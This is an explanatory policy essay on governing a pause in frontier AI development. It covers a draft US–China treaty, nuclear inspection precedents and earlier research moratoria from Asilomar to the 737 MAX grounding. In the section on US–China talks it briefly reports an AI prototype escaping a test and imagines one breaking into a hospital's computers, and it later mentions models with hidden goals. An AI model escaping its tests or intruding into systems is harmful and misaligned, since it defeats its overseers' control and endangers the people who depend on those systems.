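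American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be present at the data centre and approve each monitored run in writing before it began. If a country suspected a secret site elsewhere, it could ask for a challenge inspection, and the host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. But the whole council would have to agree to the inspection, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled this procedure, instead lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it.

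The same problem affects rulings on breaches. An accused country would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation wasn't good enough, the complaint would go to the council, which could order extra monitoring, make the country give up chips, or call for sanctions. Because the council acts only by consensus, it would probably never punish either of its own two members, though it could punish other countries, such as Brazil or France.

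The draft therefore relies on threats. Any member with credible evidence of a breach could take what it calls Protective Actions, such as sabotaging computers, seizing chips or bombing data centres. Countries should normally try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council first. The council would review an attack only afterwards, and if the United States or China had carried it out, that country could veto the finding. Scher and colleagues argue that states would defend themselves anyway, and that written rules make the threat clearer and harder to abuse. But a mistaken accusation against China or the United States could start a war between nuclear powers, which is a strong reason to give inspectors better access than the draft does.

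Only the council could end the limits for good, again by consensus, so either the United States or China could keep them in place indefinitely by refusing to agree. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting for a years-long record of success in alignment research, an established consensus that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters.

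Despite its name, the coalition would leave nearly every decision to two governments. Scientists would advise and do the technical work under a political veto, companies would have no formal role, and other countries could propose changes that the council could ignore. This is realistic, given who has the chips, but it does little for the legitimacy argument, because someone in Kenya would have no more say over an American–Chinese council than over an American regulator.

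Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the plan depends on several conditions. Frontier AI must continue to need large numbers of specialised chips, and the supply of those chips must stay concentrated enough to monitor. Countries must not already have large secret data centres. The United States and China must take the danger seriously enough to stop, and together have enough influence to bring in nearly every other country. In November 2025, they judged that the plan would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it then, but warned that progress in AI could change this. Now that AI models do a good deal of AI research, a treaty that mainly limits new training would probably need much tighter control over how companies use existing models.

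### Comparison with nuclear inspections

Much of the draft follows the rules for nuclear weapons. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 1970, has 191 members. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that members without nuclear weapons aren't making them. Scher and colleagues report that the agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities with over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. By comparison, monitoring a few hundred large data centres doesn't look impossible.

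Nuclear inspectors have an easier job than AI inspectors would in one respect, because they can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, and material fit for a bomb is physically different from ordinary reactor fuel. A chip that has just been used for a banned training run looks the same as one used to run a model for customers. On the other hand, making advanced chips is at least as hard as enriching uranium, and fewer companies can do it.

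The political difference is larger. The treaty lets the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France keep their weapons, so the strongest countries mostly inspect others. In an AI pause, the two leading countries would have to submit to the most intrusive inspections themselves. The closer precedent is arms control between Washington and Moscow, whose inspectors visited each other's missile sites. The 1991 START treaty took nine years of intermittent negotiation.

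The IAEA also can't punish anyone. Its 35-member board can find a country in breach by a majority vote, which the draft's council couldn't do to its founders. The board can then report the country to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto sanctions. In 1993 North Korea refused a special inspection that the agency had requested based on intelligence about undeclared plutonium. North Korea left the treaty in 2003, tested a bomb in 2006 and kept its weapons despite sanctions. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach, and Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day.

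People draw opposite lessons from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than many experts feared in the 1960s, so inspections and pressure can slow the spread of a technology for decades. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea withdrew. Scher and colleagues think that even one such failure with superintelligence could be fatal. A temporary halt can be enforced less strictly. If it is meant to allow six months for safety research, a cheater who gains a few weeks does some harm but doesn't defeat the purpose.

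### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and China have begun to talk about AI risk, though not about a pause. During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September 2026, they set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. Their official texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House calls the subject "Super Intelligence" and China's State Council calls it AI. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

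A channel like this could help if an American prototype escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did in July, and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers. Beijing might mistake the break-in for an attack by the US government, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. But as of mid-November, neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

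On 10 November, before another meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests could eventually help decide when to trigger a joint pause, since both governments would need to accept the test results. But *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow down. Trump also said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

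Chinese officials have sounded more cautious. At the summit Xi said AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). Two days after the visit's results came out, China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 28 September). China did not offer to stop training in either statement, and a government that is behind has an obvious reason to recommend caution to the one ahead. Still, Xi's remark suggests Beijing sees some danger in the technology.

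### Whether an agreement is achievable

Bessent thought in September that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't. Amodei also calls a general halt infeasible, although the third step of his plan is an agreement with authoritarian governments. They have good reasons for doubt, because each country would have to let its main rival into some of its most sensitive buildings, and either could gain a great deal by cheating. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would give up the American lead, that its inspections could leak secrets, and that it had no political support when they wrote it.

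They think support would appear if leaders came to believe that superintelligence could kill everyone, because then neither side would want to win the race. In the meantime, they propose smaller steps, including a shared understanding of where the world's chips are, common tests for dangerous models, and hotlines between the two governments. Washington and Beijing have now agreed to set up such a channel and to discuss testing, which is some evidence for the gradual approach, though neither government gives up much by taking these steps.

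The disagreement is partly about China's intentions, on which there is little direct evidence. The American government has said that China wouldn't pause, but it hasn't publicly offered to pause if China does. China has reasons to accept such an offer, since it would be giving up a race in which it has far fewer chips than the United States. It also has reasons to refuse, because inspectors would learn exactly how many chips it has and where it got them. Washington would give up little by making a conditional offer, since neither side would have to stop until both had agreed on the inspections.

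A short halt with a high limit would be much easier to agree on than the full treaty, because inspectors could focus on a few dozen very large sites and leave most research alone. But they would need to be ready before the halt began. Under the draft's timetable, countries would have 120 days just to declare their chips, by which time a six-month halt would be two-thirds over.

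## What earlier research moratoria show about who decides

Nobody has run an industry-wide pause in AI, so the best evidence about who can manage one comes from other fields. Since 1974, biologists or their funders have halted risky research at least three times. In 2019, aviation regulators grounded a commercial aircraft model worldwide. The table shows who made the five decisions in each case. NIH is the US National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American biomedical research.

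| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | H5N1 influenza, 2012–13 | Gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | Boeing 737 MAX, 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the trigger | A committee of scientists | The researchers | The White House | Aviation regulators |
| Ordering the halt | The same committee, by open letter | The researchers | The White House | Each country's regulator |
| Checking compliance | Colleagues, later universities and NIH | Colleagues | Funding agencies | Each country's regulator |
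| Punishing breaches | Colleagues' disapproval, later loss of grants | Colleagues' disapproval | Loss of grants | Loss of the right to fly |
| Lifting the halt | Scientists at Asilomar, then NIH | The researchers | Each department, once it had a review process | Each country's regulator |

### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

In the summer of 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, described a plan to put genes from SV40, a virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who was teaching a course she was attending, feared that the bacteria could spread cancer and telephoned Berg to object. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that Mertz gave up the experiment. Berg saw no real danger at first, but dropped the plan within months. By late 1973 other scientists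 were using recombinant DNA, made by joining genetic material from different sources, to copy frog genes in bacteria.

Berg and his colleagues published an open letter in July 1974, asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. *Trust in Science* describes them as giving bacteria new genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself. The signers could not enforce their request, but by most accounts scientists complied.

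The full halt lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if each laboratory matched its precautions to the estimated danger, but that a few experiments should still not go ahead. NIH turned these terms into guidelines in July 1976, so a scientist who ignored them could lose a grant.

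*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) presents Asilomar as proof that strict controls needn't stop progress, since decades of research followed without a documented public health incident. But that safety record would look the same if the danger had been small all along. NIH began relaxing its rules in late 1978, partly because new discoveries suggested that bacteria couldn't use most genes from higher organisms in their natural form. Asilomar is therefore better evidence that a short halt does little harm than that it prevents a disaster.

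Historians have criticised the meeting for the people and subjects it left out. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened it by ruling out discussion of genetically engineering humans and of biological weapons. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who wanted to discuss who would control the technology, but never did. Signer belonged to a group that thought scientists alone shouldn't decide who benefits from genetic engineering and who bears the risks.

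Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, also points to the absence of Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons. He would have been useful because the Soviet Union was secretly setting up a programme to use the new methods in weapons. Cobb adds that even most molecular biologists took no part in the debate.

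The narrow agenda probably helped the scientists agree in less than four days, but it also let them settle how to do the experiments safely without asking whether the public wanted them done. At a public hearing on the draft guidelines, the geneticist Roy Curtiss warned that researchers might seem to have a vested interest in the rules, and suggested consulting a wider group. The guidelines NIH published broadly followed the experts' recommendations.

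In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and asked a board of local residents to study them. After months of hearing from both sides, the residents let the work proceed with some extra safeguards. They reached much the same answer as the experts, but people in Cambridge had a say in it.

### When money arrived

Commercial interests already existed during the halt. In November 1974 Stanford applied to patent the basic technique on behalf of Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had both signed the letter. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976, and several laboratories were soon competing to copy the insulin gene.

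Compliance got worse. In early 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, put the rat insulin gene into a carrier that NIH had not yet certified. Yi reports that the team discovered the mistake on 4 February but kept studying the results before destroying the material. An observer in Boyer's laboratory at the time wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

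Genentech legally avoided the strictest rules, which covered natural DNA from higher organisms, by paying chemists to build an insulin gene from scratch. This was arguably safer, because the gene contained no unknown stretches of DNA, and in that sense the guidelines worked. But it also shows how quickly a company will look for a way around a rule. An AI developer facing a limit on training computation would have the same reason to find a method that the limit didn't cover.

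Researchers who stop alone can lose credit for a discovery. Berg's laboratory gave up its cloning experiment in 1971, and two years later Cohen and Boyer succeeded, working with one of Berg's own students. Yi writes that Berg's group lost its priority as a result, and that this made him "quite upset". Berg still won a Nobel Prize in 1980 for related work, but a company that loses its lead has no such consolation.

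### H5N1 influenza

In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for humans in flu research. The unaltered virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it didn't spread from person to person. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* notes that the US government had funded both projects.

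The government asked its biosecurity advisers to review the two papers before publication. The advisers had no legal power to stop publication. They first recommended leaving out details that could help someone misuse the research. In March 2012 they reversed their position and supported publication, voting unanimously for a revised version of one paper and 12 to 6 for the other.

Meanwhile, the researchers themselves had stopped the experiments. In January 2012, 39 flu scientists announced a 60-day pause on work that could make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. The pause lasted a year. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025), the original signers and one other scientist then declared it over. Leading researchers had argued that some countries had met the conditions for resuming and others were close.

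The length of the pause suggests that people who run their own halt don't always end it early. But the researchers were judging whether their own work could restart, and they didn't wait for every government to be ready. NIH issued its framework for funding H5N1 research only in February 2013, a month after the halt ended. The Scientist reported that at a meeting the previous December, Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute for infectious diseases, predicted that researchers without NIH money would restart sooner.

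The pause did give officials time to write rules, and Epstein finds that later US policies kept the framework's basic structure. The framework described the experiments that would trigger a review, set conditions that every proposal had to meet, and assigned the review to people above the agency that wanted to fund the work, to reduce conflicts of interest.

The condition Epstein considers most important allowed a laboratory to create a new flu virus only if the virus could also arise through natural evolution. Otherwise, scientists would be creating the danger they were studying. A developer that builds a dangerous AI model to study it faces a similar question, and usually answers that a competitor would have built it anyway. That may be true, but developers could all agree to stop, whereas flu viruses would have kept evolving during a research pause.

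### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties, which in this debate usually means making a virus more dangerous or easier to catch. In 2014, US government laboratories admitted that they had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox, and contaminated a mild flu virus with H5N1. None of these accidents involved gain-of-function research, but they undermined confidence that even the best laboratories could do it safely.

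On 17 October 2014 the White House paused federal funding for work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. An agency head could exempt a project urgently needed for public health or national security. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* also encouraged researchers who already had federal money for such work to stop it voluntarily.

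The pause stopped 21 projects, of which 10 later received exemptions, NIH director Francis Collins told reporters (Scientific American, *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*). The exemptions could be read as a loophole or as officials correcting a scope they had first set too widely. Either way, whoever grants exemptions has a large share of the power to end a pause.

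The White House said from the start that this pause would end once a public review had led to a new policy, but it set no deadline. The review included two national symposia, a risk-benefit study of about 1,000 pages, and recommendations from the government's biosecurity advisers in May 2016. The White House published guidance in January 2017, and the health department turned it into a framework that December. NIH resumed funding on 19 December, three years and two months after the pause began.

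The pause on gain-of-function research had the advantage of a process for restarting the work. *The Law of Stop* finds that current provisions for stopping AI almost entirely neglect how to restart in stages as evidence comes in. But some experts thought that even the slow gain-of-function process left out a step. Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University told CIDRAP, in *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, that he would have liked to see whether the federal framework worked before the moratorium ended.

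The framework applied to experiments that scientists could "reasonably anticipate" would create a pathogen able to cause a pandemic. Some researchers objected that nobody can know what an experiment will produce before doing it. Epstein replies that it makes no sense to finish a project in order to learn whether it should have started. AI developers have the same difficulty with a model they haven't trained yet. Epstein's reply applies to them too, so someone has to forecast the result before training starts, and it matters who does.

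In practice, reviewers considered only four proposals under the framework in about seven years. They approved two with changes, allowed only the less risky parts of a third, and rejected the fourth. Yet in a survey that Epstein cites, 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Either many respondents misunderstood the definition or most of the research was not being reviewed.

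Another weakness is that an agency that has already decided to fund a project is badly placed to decide whether it needs outside review. In one disputed case, NIH decided that its own grant for coronavirus research in Wuhan fell outside both the pause and the later framework, though it ordered the laboratory to stop and report if a modified virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. Epstein thinks the wording allowed NIH to decide this. A developer applying its own safety framework is in a similar position to NIH.

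### The return of restrictions

President Trump tightened the rules again in May 2025 with an executive order suspending federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research. The suspension affected 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to the Chinese site Huxiu. The projects were still suspended in September 2026.

In July 2026 the suspension led to a ban on federal funding. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) applies the ban to research with any of seven dangerous outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible or recreating an extinct one, if the consequences for society could be serious. An independent body will review borderline proposals, normally within 90 days. Scientists or institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. Critics of an AI pause fear a similar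 outcome, in which a temporary halt becomes permanent, although this suspension covered different projects from the one that ended in 2017.

The American Society for Microbiology objects that the categories are broad enough to hold back work on infectious diseases, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, told Huxiu's source that the policy could turn out either too loose or too strict. Vague categories may lead scientists to avoid useful work that officials would have allowed, and may let riskier work through under a different description.

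The new policy also doesn't restrict purely computational work, even when its purpose is to design new biological agents, unless it involves certain foreign organisations. Scientists who can't use federal money to make a more dangerous virus can still use it to design one on a computer.

### Why a funder could stop biologists

The US government could pause this research without a new law because it was paying for it, but it had no such power over privately funded laboratories. In 2017 Lipsitch asked for the pause to cover privately funded work too, and according to the 2026 policy, stopping all research of this kind would still take new legislation.

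That exception covers nearly all frontier AI development. Developers pay for training with investors' money and sales revenue, so withdrawing federal research grants would stop almost none of it. The government has some influence as a customer, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that a developer can lose government business and keep training. Chip suppliers have leverage closer to what NIH had, because no developer can train a frontier model without chips. But suppliers earn money from every chip they sell, so they have no reason to cut off a developer unless a government makes them.

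The difference between the H5N1 pause and a pause in frontier AI comes from how much each participant would lose, not from how many must agree. The H5N1 pause needed the agreement of 39 scientists, whereas a handful of chief executives could halt most frontier training in the United States. A virologist who waited a year might publish second, but could work on other viruses in the meantime. Frontier training is a developer's main business, and the same delay might cost it billions of dollars.

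The biologists could also define the dangerous experiments fairly precisely in a sentence and carry on with the rest of biology. An AI training run produces useful and dangerous abilities together, so a halt aimed at the dangerous ones usually stops the useful ones too. These cases support asking scientists to define a hazard and draft the terms for resuming. They are weak evidence that a voluntary halt would last among companies competing for revenue, and the insulin race is evidence that it would not.

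### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing had billions of dollars at stake when regulators grounded its newest airliner, the 737 MAX. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the plane in March 2017. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed less than five months later, killing 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). In both crashes, a faulty sensor led software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it.

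The planes kept flying after the first crash. The FAA told airlines to remind pilots how to respond while Boeing worked on a software repair. An internal FAA analysis estimated that, without a repair, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency judged that the reminder would keep the risk acceptable until the repair was ready, but the second crash happened before then.

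Regulators then disagreed about how much evidence they needed. China grounded the plane on 11 March 2019, the day after the Ethiopian crash, and the European Union followed on the 12th. The FAA, which was closest to the manufacturer and knew the most about the plane, was among the last to act. It said on the 12th that it had no basis for a grounding, then ordered one on the 13th after satellite data suggested that the two flights had behaved alike. China and Europe wanted reassurance that the plane was safe and didn't wait, as the FAA did, for evidence of danger.

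Each regulator also decided for itself when to end the grounding. Boeing expected the plane back within months, but the FAA kept it grounded for 20 months. Boeing had to separate some wiring and change MCAS so that it compared two sensors and was limited in how often it could act. Pilots had to train in a simulator. In September 2020, officials and crews from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union met in London to review the training, Good Morning America reported. The FAA lifted its order that November. Europe did so in January 2021, after its own review, and Chinese airlines didn't resume passenger flights until January 2023.

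Boeing lost around $20 billion in direct costs but could do little to evade the grounding, because regulators already had the legal power to impose it and everyone can see whether an airliner is flying. National regulators also made separate decisions, which provided a check on the FAA. A mistake would have mattered much more if one regulator had controlled the whole process.

### What went wrong with delegation

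The FAA had relied on Boeing to do much of the certification. American law lets the agency authorise a manufacturer's employees to check designs on its behalf, partly because the manufacturer has far more engineers who know the aircraft than the agency does. The same argument supports leaving AI tests to developers.

The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blamed both Boeing and the FAA. Boeing failed to classify its MCAS flight-control software as critical to safety, which helped it avoid closer FAA scrutiny and more pilot training, according to an extract in Good Morning America. The Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf had a conflict of interest, since their employer wanted the plane approved quickly. FAA managers also overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House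 report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). Better inspectors would not have solved that problem, because managers could still have ignored them.

AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* reports that one of the committee's investigators was struck that such an unsafe plane had complied with FAA regulations. An AI audit that only checks whether a company follows its own controls could produce the same result. Stephen Dickson, then head of the FAA, denied that the certification system was broken but accepted that it could improve. He had a point, since American airlines had an excellent safety record in the decade before the crashes, when manufacturers were doing much of the certification work. Delegating this work to manufacturers seems to be effective until one has a strong reason to hide something, and then the regulator needs people who can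 find it without the manufacturer's help.

The comparison with AI has limits here too. Regulators grounded one model of aircraft, so airlines could keep flying others and Boeing's rival Airbus could keep selling. A general pause would leave customers with existing AI models but stop every developer from building a better one. Engineers could also trace the crashes to particular parts, repair those parts and test the repairs, but nobody has an equally reliable way to show that an AI model has no hidden goals. Regulators grounded the MAX only after two crashes had killed 346 people. If an AI regulator also waited for a second accident, the first might already have done far more damage than both crashes together.
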